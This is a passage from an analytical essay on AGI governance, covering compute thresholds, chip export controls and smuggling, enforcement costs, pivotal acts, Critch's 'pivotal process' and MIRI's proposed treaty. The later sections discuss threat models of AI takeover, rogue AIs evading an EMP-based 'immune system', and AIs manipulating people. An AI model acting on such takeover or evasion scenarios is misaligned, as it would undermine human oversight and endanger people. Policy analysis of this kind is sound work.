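Setting the threshold ten times lower therefore extends coverage by nine months to two years. Adding a minimum cost widens the gap. As amended, SB 1047 would have covered only models whose training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. With sixfold annual progress and chips getting cheaper at the usual rate, the cost of matching a $225 million run would fall below $100 million in less than five months.

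A regulator could instead lower the threshold every year. In its framework, Anthropic provides for an annual review of which developers to cover and acknowledges that dangerous models may come to need less compute. The next table tracks a 10^26 FLOP system with sixfold progress and cheaper chips, assuming a 90-day training run.

| Years after the first system | Compute needed, in FLOP | H100 chips needed | Cost of the run |
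|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 52,000 | $225 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 8,700 | $27 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1,450 | $3.1 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 240 | $370,000 |

At first the regulator would have to watch a few companies with very large data centres, but three years later it would have to watch everyone who could rent 240 chips for three months, many of whom would be training harmless models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, already above the threshold for the second year. The threshold would fall more slowly if much of the progress came from methods that work only at large scale, but each reduction would still bring in smaller groups.

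A threshold based on what a model can do would not have to move. The NSA's classified hacking test works this way, and Anthropic suggests that the law may eventually need such a threshold. OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggest using perplexity as the measure, which is lower when a model predicts text better, however much compute went into the model.

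A limit on perplexity might still miss a dangerous newcomer. As thezvi points out, OpenAI's perplexity scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of the gain in capability came from training after the stage that perplexity measures. A newcomer could stay within the limit and use later training to give its model a forbidden ability.

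Scores are also hard to compare between companies because developers split text into tokens differently. Microsoft could compare one of its models directly with OpenAI's only because both split text the same way and OpenAI let Microsoft use its private test material. If a law adopted that test, newcomers would also need the material, and an incumbent should not be able to refuse them access.

Another problem with testing a model's abilities is that someone must train it first. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law triggered by dangerous abilities would also give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. A small group that secretly built a model with such abilities would not submit it for testing, so the authorities would have to find the group some other way, perhaps through the 240 chips it had rented.

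## Could a barrier hold in every country for decades?

An American court can stop a small group that secretly trains a dangerous model on 240 rented chips in Texas, but it can do little if the group is in a country whose government won't cooperate. Capturing the American regulator wouldn't give incumbents any more power there.

Strict rules in one country can also lead developers to move to another. Kembery expects moving to become easier as AI projects need fewer people and smaller data centres. Developers in a country with lax standards could then release models that undermine precautions everywhere else.

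A state can also pay costs that would stop a company, because it doesn't need to make a profit. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. A government that saw a foreign AGI as a military threat might consider that a small price for its own. Some governments already back AI developers. Kembery lists the United Arab Emirates' Falcon and Saudi Arabia's Allam as state-led models with open weights.

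But almost every developer, public or private, depends on a few suppliers of advanced chips, so governments that control those suppliers can obstruct projects far outside their borders.

### The supply chain for chips

The American company Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Each chip also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory to feed it data quickly. This memory comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea.

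TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. ASML also has 98.7% of the market for immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that focuses light through a layer of water. Manufacturers can use these older machines to make what the industry calls 7-nanometre chips by exposing the same layer of a chip several times. TSMC started making such chips in 2018 and has since reached two nanometres.

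In 2019 the United States persuaded the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV machine to China, and export controls have kept these machines out of China ever since. Partly because of such controls, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Even so, China has plenty of computing power to match an existing system. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100 chips, including chips its companies rent abroad. A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP would need less than 2% of them. If the first AGI took 100 times as much training compute, a 90-day run would need 5.2 million chips, more than China has. But if algorithms became six times as efficient each year, a tenth of China's chips would be enough after about 20 months.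 Export controls can therefore keep China behind the frontier for much longer than they can keep it from matching an existing system.

### Export controls in late 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but it has also loosened the rules. In January 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS began reviewing certain sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The change covers chips up to Nvidia's H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Progress, estimates that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. One condition of the rule limits a product's shipments to China to half of its shipments to American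 customers.

Chinese officials then privately told companies to stop ordering Nvidia chips, and vice-premier Ding Xuexiang warned that large AI users who refused Chinese chips were traitors, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese summary of reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that by May, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the company's share of the Chinese market at zero.

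In November, the United States tightened its controls by restricting remote access to chips. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. The rule also applies to companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under US arms embargoes. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

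The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked to work as one. The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad. Their owner needs American permission to start renting them to a Chinese company above the limit, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because BIS thinks chips sent there are especially likely to end up in China.

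The rule may not last. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of disagreement within the government. BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power, and had asked Congress for a law that would let it control remote access. A company that loses business might therefore challenge the rule in court.

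Even if the rule survives, falling costs will weaken it. In 90 days, 750 H100s can perform about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a run of that size could match a 10^26 FLOP system within two and a half years.

The same rule repealed an export control on certain AI model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Biden administration had issued the control in January 2025, but the government never enforced it.

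Nvidia, the company with the most at stake in these controls, is a supplier that wants to sell more chips. It consulted Alibaba and ByteDance, two potential Chinese customers, about proposed American licence terms for its H200 chip, according to Seattle Chinese Times' *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). It is unclear whether their advice affected the final terms. If Nvidia captured export policy, the barrier would probably get weaker, even if American AI developers wanted a stronger one.

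### Smuggled and rented chips

Smugglers have moved large numbers of chips into China despite the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total computing power. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also estimated how many chips dealers sold inside China, using reports on the number of dealers and the size of their orders. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second gave 700,000. Both estimates are uncertain because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected, and many of the allegations remain unproven in court. But even the low end of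 the combined range would be enough for five runs of 10^26 FLOP at once.

Trade statistics provide separate evidence of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that people had smuggled computers with Nvidia chips into China, The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports. He said Nvidia had never knowingly diverted its technology and blamed a long supply chain, saying the chips come "from our customers' customers' customer".

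The US Justice Department has brought only about six smuggling cases, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of routing $510 million worth of servers to China. The smugglers allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. At a congressional hearing in February, one member said BIS had only 11 officers abroad to check how buyers use controlled goods (Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*). More officers would probably catch more smugglers, but even if they had stopped 90% of the smuggling that Epoch AI estimates, China would still have 66,000 smuggled H100s, more than one such run requires.

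Chinese companies could also rent American chips abroad, which was easier than smuggling them. Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The November rule targets these rentals and may slow China more than better policing of smugglers would. A data centre has a known owner and address and needs a steady supply of new chips, so the United States can threaten to cut off that supply.

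### How soon China could make its own chips

American export controls would no longer restrict China if it could make enough good chips itself, but it is still far from matching Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's best chip is about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia started shipping in 2022.

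Huawei's main shortage is memory. Much of its past production relied on foreign memory that it had stockpiled or smuggled. If it had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

China needs its own lithography machines to make far more chips without foreign equipment. The AI Futures Project used ASML's history to estimate how long this might take. ASML's customers began commercial 5-nanometre production with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years after ASML had a machine about as advanced as China's 2025 prototype. At the same pace, China would reach this stage between 2037 and 2039. Similar calculations suggest that China could have its own immersion DUV machines for commercial-scale 7-nanometre production in the mid-2030s.

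China could develop these lithography machines faster than ASML did because it knows which approach worked, can hire ASML's former employees and can take older machines apart. A national chip fund also plans to invest $48 billion in its current phase, partly in lithography. ASML's suppliers had to expect a profit before they invested, but AI Futures Project points out that Chinese firms can count on support from a government that wants the machines for strategic reasons.

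Recent news suggests that China is getting its own DUV machines sooner than the forecast implies. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reported that the state-owned company Aishengna had begun production. It reportedly planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The machines still need testing, and even if they work, factories may not be able to make good chips cheaply with them.

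EUV is much further off. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* describes a prototype in a secret Shenzhen laboratory that produces EUV light but has not made a working chip. People involved call the programme a "Manhattan Project" for semiconductors. Its official deadline for working chips is 2028, though some of them think 2030 is more realistic. In October, a Chinese start-up displayed a separate light source with a claimed power of 15 watts. ASML's commercial machines reached 250 watts in 2018 and 2019, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*.

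The United States could make it harder for China to make advanced chips. The MATCH Act, still a bill in August, would ban selling immersion DUV machines to China's main chipmakers and servicing the ones they already have. According to Tom's Hardware, China uses these machines to make all its advanced chips. ASML's finance chief has argued that the ban would push China to build its own tools.

Chip controls could therefore keep China well behind the United States in computing power into the 2030s. But if all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 were available for training, they would match the peak speed of about 17 clusters of 52,000 H100s each. They would do less in practice because Huawei's software is less mature. Even so, a state determined to build a comparable system would need only a small part of one year's production.

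### Why few states built nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the most encouraging precedent for a lasting barrier. In March 1963, when four countries had them, President John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

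Kennedy was warning about what might happen if efforts to stop the spread failed, so the low count is partly a result of those efforts. The United States protected allies that might otherwise have wanted their own bombs, and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. Most countries also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows inspectors to check their civilian nuclear facilities.

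Secret knowledge did not keep the number of nuclear-armed countries low. In 1964, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country without nuclear expertise could design a bomb. It hired physicists with new doctorates, no weapons experience and no access to classified research. They rejected a simple gun-type bomb as too easy and chose the harder implosion design, which squeezes plutonium with explosives. When they needed to run a test, they described it and the laboratory told them what the result would have been. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a credible design.

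The harder part is getting the plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Enriching uranium takes thousands of precisely made centrifuges, and producing plutonium takes a reactor and a plant to separate it from spent fuel. These facilities are expensive and hard to hide, and few companies sell the equipment.

Even so, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan found a way around the controls. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs and supplier details back to Pakistan. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and gave Libya a bomb design. In 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which then gave up its programme. Libya had spent years on the programme without building a working enrichment plant.

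AI chips resemble enriched uranium in that few companies can make them and a large stock is hard to hide. But a bomb needs roughly as much uranium now as it did decades ago, while the compute needed to match a given AI model's performance falls severalfold each year. Chips are also ordinary commercial goods that companies buy by the million. Libya bought centrifuge designs but still had to build the centrifuges, whereas someone who steals an AI model's weights needs only enough chips to run it.

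Determined states also got past the nuclear barrier, including one as poor as North Korea. The world has survived this because owning a bomb does not destroy it. If Yudkowsky is right that one careless developer of AGI could kill everyone, limiting AGI to nine countries, as with nuclear weapons, would not be enough.

### How New York's taxi licences lost their value

New York's taxi licences show that a barrier protecting incumbents can last for generations and then fail quickly. In 1937, the city limited the number of cabs that could pick up passengers on the street. Each cab needed a metal badge called a medallion, which originally cost $10. Owners had a strong reason to oppose new medallions, and in 2014 there were still fewer than 14,000. By then a medallion sold for more than $1 million.

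Uber had started in the city in 2011. Its passengers ordered cars by phone instead of hailing them, so its drivers could use a type of licence that the city did not limit. By 2018, around 80,000 cars worked for Uber and similar services, and medallions sold for less than $200,000. Reckless lending also contributed to the collapse, because it had inflated the price. The city limited new licences for app-based cars that year, but these cars already far outnumbered the taxis.

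An AI law based on training compute has the same weakness as the taxi medallion. A model that needs less compute can fall outside the law, just as an Uber ride did not count as a street hail. The taxi barrier lasted more than 70 years because for most of that time nobody had a convenient substitute for hailing a cab. In AI, better algorithms produce substitutes every year.

The comparison is weaker on enforcement. New Yorkers liked Uber, and city officials would have angered them by banning it. Voters might accept much stricter enforcement against a system they thought could kill them. Governments would also try harder to stop it than they did to protect taxi owners, as they have with the spread of nuclear weapons, but they would have to detect the system before they could stop it.

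### What enforcement would require as costs fall

Governments could at first enforce a barrier by watching a few giant data centres, but later they would have to watch mid-sized clusters, and finally ordinary hardware. The table shows when the first two stages might end, assuming 90-day training runs on H100 chips. The first stage ends when fewer than 10,000 chips are enough to train a system that matches the first AGI. The second ends when eight are enough, the number in a single server. The slowest rate, 2.23-fold a year, is the low estimate from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

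| Compute for the first AGI | Yearly algorithmic progress | Years until 10,000 chips are enough | Years until one server is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.23-fold | 2.1 | 10.9 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3-fold | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 6-fold | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 2.23-fold | 7.8 | 16.7 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 3-fold | 5.7 | 12.2 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 6-fold | 3.5 | 7.5 |

Watching large data centres would thus be enough for one to eight years. A single server would be enough for a run in less than two decades in all of these cases. Better chips would shorten these times. The dates for a single server are much less certain, because they assume that progress continues at the same rate until a run needs thousands of times less compute. An AGI may always need much more compute than one server can provide, in which case the cluster stage could last indefinitely.

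As long as training takes a giant data centre, enforcement is fairly easy. Governments can find such sites by their buildings and electricity use, and they can track who buys chips in bulk. Kembery notes that they could monitor how much computing a customer does without learning what it is for, so customers would lose little privacy. The main difficulty is diplomatic, because China and the United States would each have to let outsiders check its sites or find another way to reassure the other.

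To control mid-sized clusters, governments would have to watch many more people. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and find out who owns them, as they are already expected to under the November rule for chips that Chinese companies might use. Chips might have to report their location, and Nvidia plans to require location checks for some overseas cloud customers. Most of the people under surveillance would be doing harmless work in universities, hospitals and start-ups, and some would have to reveal confidential projects to prove it.

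A developer could also avoid attention by spreading its training over many sites. Kembery describes DiPaCo, a Google DeepMind method for training parts of a model at different sites that rarely need to communicate. In one experiment, a model built from paths of 150 million parameters matched a conventional model of 1.3 billion parameters and took 45% less time to train. Stopping such a project might mean acting against 256 sites, some of them in other countries.

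When Kembery wrote in 2024, online markets where people rent out spare computing power were not yet a practical way to escape the rules. One such market, Akash, offered only 85 A100 chips, the model before the H100. These markets could become more important as training needs fewer chips. Kembery suggests letting people rent small amounts anonymously, requiring them to disclose their identity or purpose above a limit, and shutting down markets that refuse, as police do with online drug markets. Like a compute threshold, the limit would have to keep falling, so anonymous users could do less and less.

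Once an ordinary server or a few gaming computers could train a comparable system, governments would have to control equipment that millions of people own. They could require monitoring software on every powerful chip, but that would not affect chips already sold unless governments seized or replaced them. They could search homes and offices, or punish people for sharing model weights and research. Kembery calls regulating nearly every device as powerful as a smartphone a "colossal and impossible task". Restrictions on research would also conflict with free speech and the right to share in scientific progress. Kembery wants considerable evidence that the danger is real, and not a pretext for regulatory capture by large AI companies, before a government restricts even the number of AI chips.

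An authoritarian state might be able to enforce such controls at home, but not abroad. Every other country would need to be equally strict for as long as people could still build a dangerous AGI. Governments that enforced the controls would also have surveillance powers they could use against their opponents.

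## Would shutting out newcomers be enough to make a pivotal act unnecessary?

Even a perfect barrier to newcomers would leave the other incumbents free to match the first AGI, probably within months. A barrier could therefore replace a pivotal act only if the incumbents were already safe or somebody could make them safe.

### The danger from a few incumbents

The risk of a catastrophe rises with the number of developers who have an AGI. Suppose each one has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, whatever the others do. The chance that *n* developers get through *t* years without a catastrophe is then 0.99^(*n* × *t*).

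| Developers with an AGI | Chance of no catastrophe in 10 years | Chance of no catastrophe in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 74% |
| 5 | about 60% | 22% |
| 50 | 0.7% | less than 0.0001% |

With fifty developers, a catastrophe within ten years is almost certain. Reducing the number to five lowers the chance to about 40%, which is still terrible. For a 90% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, each of the five would have to cut its yearly risk of causing one to about 0.2%.

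The 1% figure is invented, and the calculation leaves out several factors. Developers who use the same methods may make the same mistakes. If they shared every flaw, fifty developers would be about as dangerous as one, and keeping newcomers out would achieve little. But newcomers might be more careless than incumbents, which would make a barrier more useful. The yearly risk could fall as researchers learned more about alignment, or rise as the systems became more powerful. A careful developer might also use its AGI to protect the world from the others.

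The calculation also ignores that competition could make every developer more careless. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of an AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival country. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. If five powers each once took a 10% risk of losing control, the chance that all five kept control would be 59%.

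A barrier might ease this pressure somewhat. *Slowing AI*, a series of forum posts, argues that leading developers can coordinate more easily when there are fewer of them, and that a leader with a longer head start can slow down later without losing the lead. High costs also protect that head start better than some safety rules do. For example, a temporary ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP would let other developers catch up, while more expensive computing would slow everyone about equally. But a barrier to newcomers does not lengthen the leader's head start over another incumbent.

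Somebody would still have to supervise the incumbents, and a regulator they had captured would be badly placed to do it. The regulator would depend on them for information and perhaps for its officials' next jobs. If only a few developers were licensed, it might also hesitate to shut one down that businesses and government departments relied on.

Even an honest regulator can draw companies' attention to the wrong problems. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* includes a short story in which a member of a company's safety team worries that a new model has dangerous abilities nobody has explored. The model has passed the standard safety checks but has become worse at recognising faces. The manager cuts the employee off, because the team's first priority is to get the model past the regulator. The story is fiction and proves nothing, but companies in many industries do put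 most of their effort into whatever an inspector measures.

Supporters of AI regulation disagree about how seriously they have taken this danger. In the discussion of Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), the researcher Richard Ngo wrote that supporters had published little on how regulatory capture could make a catastrophe more likely. Ngo also worried that governments might be worse at alignment than companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, replied that he had often raised capture in private and considered it the most likely outcome. He said this had made him question whether their work was helping.

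### Pressure inside a single project

A barrier that shut out all but one developer would remove the race between companies, but the people inside the remaining project might still have reasons to hurry. *Shutting down all competing AI projects* (2024) describes an extreme case. A group of people with artificially enhanced intelligence builds a limited AI that ends all outside competition and gives them unlimited time to design a final, much more powerful AI. The members with the newest enhancements then realise that the enhancement process has changed their values, and that the others can vote to exclude them from every later decision if they find out. These members therefore want to launch the final AI immediately, using an existing design, and as the most capable people in the group they may well persuade the others.

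In a more familiar version from the post, the public controls the limited AI, and a two-thirds majority can launch the final one. If the majority's favoured design is slowly losing support, its supporters have a reason to vote for it while they still have two-thirds of the vote, even if nobody has checked it properly.

Haste is dangerous because a serious design flaw can go unnoticed for years. One well-known proposal would have an AI do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Its latest published version turned out to give extra influence to people who want to hurt others for the sake of hurting them, so an AI that followed it exactly could bring about an outcome worse than extinction.

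The story about enhanced humans becomes less likely with each added detail, and it shows only that a project without competitors can still be short of time. Ordinary companies face similar pressure, such as when a chief executive expects the board to fire them or a government partner faces an election. A developer that had carried out a pivotal act by forcibly stopping every other project could be just as divided, so internal pressure is no reason to prefer a pivotal act to a barrier.

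### Power in a few hands

Incumbents could be dangerous even if they never lost control of their systems. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI proposal, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if a private company built an obedient superintelligence (an AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task), perhaps one to ten individuals would control it. They see few ways to stop those people from making their power permanent. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, also argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give people, and how much easier it would make dangerous technologies to create, rather than an AI escaping control.

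A barrier to newcomers makes this problem worse. In the 1% calculation, fewer developers are always better, so one is best. But a single developer would have no competitor able to resist it. Reducing the number of developers lowers the risk of an accident but raises the risk that somebody dominates everyone else, and nobody knows how many developers would make the total risk lowest.

A pivotal act concentrates power even more, because whoever carries it out must be able to overrule every company and government. Some defenders accept that this is an enormous moral hazard, but answer that the developer should end the immediate danger and then leave decisions about the long-term future to a much wider group, so that no small group's values become permanent. This plan depends on the restraint of whoever holds the power at the time.

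### Could an early AGI make latecomers harmless?

The case for stopping newcomers has so far assumed that an AGI built years after the first could still destroy the world. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* (2023), a post by Otto Barten, lists three ways to be safe from such an AGI. An aligned AI could perform a pivotal act, lasting regulation could stop anyone from building an unsafe AI, or aligned AIs could defend the world against unsafe ones indefinitely. Barten, who directs the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, expected attackers to have the advantage over defenders and put most hope in regulation.

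A commenter thought Barten had given up on defence too easily. If an AI is aligned well enough to do research and run factories and security forces, its owners can use it to reach the limits of technology and then build industry in space using unclaimed resources. A later AI might match that technology but would have far fewer resources. For example, if both industries started at the same size and doubled every year, the one with a five-year head start would stay 32 times as large as the other.

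The commenter then argued that defenders could counter the main ways a small group might attack. Physical barriers, detectors and sterilisation could stop biological weapons. A very rich defender could find and fix any software flaw that a poor attacker could discover. Defenders could even stop nuclear weapons if they had millions of interceptors for each one. If physics allowed a small group to destroy everybody despite such defences, the larger civilisation would learn of it first and could ban the technology then. On this view, a ban on new AGI projects is necessary only if the first AGIs are not really aligned.

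Barten replied that an aligned AI would have to respect what people want, and that people would not want this. Watching something powerful and alien grow in space would frighten most of them, whatever its makers said about its values. In a democracy, winning their consent could take a very long time. Barten added that an AI might be able to take over the world before any AI could build a large industry in space, in which case defences would come too late.

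The commenter answered that governments might not have much time to deliberate. Growth that fast could let one country safely disarm its nuclear rivals, so the rivals would have to either make a verifiable agreement to hold back or expand just as quickly. This makes the plan look less like peaceful defence, because a developer whose industry could disarm every other state would be close to having the means for a pivotal act, whether or not it used them.

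Scher and colleagues are also sceptical of relying on defence. They think at least one new technology will almost certainly be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against, and suggest biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may get better tools before hospitals and power grids are fully protected. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, an essay from January 2025, argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. A reader objected that this requires aligned AIs to have a defence against every dangerous technology, which is a lot to prove. Some attacks may also be psychological rather than physical, and it is probably easier to train an AI to manipulate people than to protect their judgement.

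Others find this too pessimistic. One reader of Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* doubted that attackers have such a large advantage in most fields and named biotechnology as the closest exception. Another expected several AGIs of similar ability to appear at about the same time, in which case what the first one does matters less.

If defence can work, a temporary barrier could be worth having, because it would only have to last until the defences were ready. Price alone might keep a group with $100 million from matching a $100 billion AGI for about three years, though it would not delay rival incumbents that long. Three years might be enough to repair most important software, but building a dominant industry in space in that time would take an extraordinary acceleration.

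### Critch's pivotal process

Critch accepts that the world needs a drastic change of course but thinks a single company should not plan to impose it. A company that intended to shut down its competitors would have to hire people willing to attack the rest of the world. Other institutions would distrust it, and as it grew, its employees would begin to distrust one another. Departing staff would also reveal the plan. Competitors would then race harder, partly to protect themselves and partly to carry out pivotal acts of their own. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* adds that a chief executive would have to worry about employees leaving with the AGI on a thumb drive because they had their own idea of the greater good.

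Critch also points out that if other projects would eventually destroy the world, the usual argument shows that somebody must stop them, but not that the first developer must do it alone. Before a company has AGI, it will probably have systems whose abilities surprise people. It could show these to governments and other influential outsiders, who might then support strict regulation.

Critch's alternative is a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each carry out part of the change. Critch's example is an "immune system" for AI, which would make the world's computers much more secure and use a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to disable any machine that appeared to be running a rogue AI. Building this system would be a pivotal act if one company did it all, but a pivotal process if several companies and governments designed the devices and installed them in their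 own territories. Critch expects the process to be difficult to coordinate but safer, because the world would change a piece at a time and no single group would alarm everyone else.

Yudkowsky replied that the plan sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his own example to be frank about how scary such plans are.

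Another reply warned that extra institutions would cause delay. Its writer expected AGI to destroy the world within a few years of the first group learning how to build it, unless a pivotal act or process was finished first. Careful projects were already likely to be slower than careless ones, so more procedures could stop them from acting in time. The writer compared this to American restrictions on COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which reduced the harm from faulty tests but caused much more harm by leaving people untested. The writer would accept a process if it proved the best option, but did not want to rule out single acts in advance.

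A commenter with a career in hardware and software security considered whether a rogue AI could disable the immune system. Designers could protect it by letting the computers that scan internet traffic send only simple, encrypted alerts to an isolated supervisor, with a person reviewing each alert. But even if nobody hacked the system, it could miss rogue AIs if its detection method was too cautious, or attack innocent computers, possibly in another country, if the method was too sensitive. Nobody in the discussion knew how to recognise a rogue AI reliably.

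Keeping newcomers out through high costs and lobbying is also a process with many participants, and it causes less alarm than a secret plan to disable competitors. However, the participants in Critch's process would be deliberately trying to make the world safer, and their efforts would also cover an incumbent's AI.

### Regulation that covers everyone

Barten argues that aligning one AGI would hardly change which regulations the world needs. Unless its owner performed a pivotal act, governments would still have to prevent careless people from building or running an unsafe one. A regulatory system that could exclude everyone except a few approved companies could exclude those companies too. The world would then be safe as long as the rules held, even if nobody had solved alignment.

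If captured regulation could keep newcomers out, governments could apply the same barrier to incumbents. They would have little reason to exempt incumbents that had not yet shown their systems were safe. Barten would let a company build AGI once it had shown this.

One critic replied that permanent enforcement would need a society more stable than any state in history, and that such a society might be impossible to reform. Democracies divide power because they assume that some leaders will abuse it, and an agency able to find every AI project for centuries could also find every dissident. Barten expected democracy and free expression to survive, with some companies and researchers losing freedoms as many industries already do. The critic's objection gets stronger as the cost of building AGI falls and the agency has to watch more people.

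Barten has since been less certain about some of this. In later comments, he listed whether defence beats offence and whether a long pause is achievable among the main unresolved questions about AI risk. He has also proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

### MIRI's proposed agreement

Scher and colleagues have worked out a similar idea in much more detail. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped progress towards superintelligence, by incumbents and newcomers alike, possibly for decades. The agreement would also aim to stop development before anyone had an AGI that could automate AI research. It has four main parts:

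- **Training limits.** Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.
- **Chip controls.** Owners could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place only if inspectors monitored the site. Governments would search for existing chips and track new ones from the factory.
- **Research limits.** Members would prohibit research that made general AI more capable or made the agreement harder to verify, while allowing specialised AI such as software for self-driving cars.
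- **Enforcement.** The coalition would use export controls and sanctions against violators, and could disrupt a dangerous project if those failed.

The chip limit is low enough to make secret training very slow. At 25% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about eight years to perform 10^24 FLOP. But they could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a month, so a small unmonitored group could still do some training that was supposed to require approval.

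The limits on research are the most unusual part, and they directly address falling costs. Without them, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, even if the compute needed fell only threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume. Some discoveries would make it fall suddenly. The Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Enforcement would rely partly on interviews, whistleblowers and spies, and by the proposal's estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research.

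That estimate is a year old, and AI has since taken over more of the work, including about a quarter of Anthropic's by the company's own measure. As that share grows, interviewing human researchers will reveal less. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can do much of the research, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would be more intrusive. The training limit may also need to be lower now. If algorithms improved sixfold over the past year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP could match a system that needed 6 × 10^24 FLOP in late 2025, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 took.

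Scher and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in their proposal. It would give up many benefits of AI, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. A country that left the agreement could quickly start using its chips again, whereas it might need a decade or more to rebuild an industry that the coalition had dismantled. As of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to sign such an agreement. Scher and colleagues hope governments will start with transparency measures and add stricter limits as political support grows.

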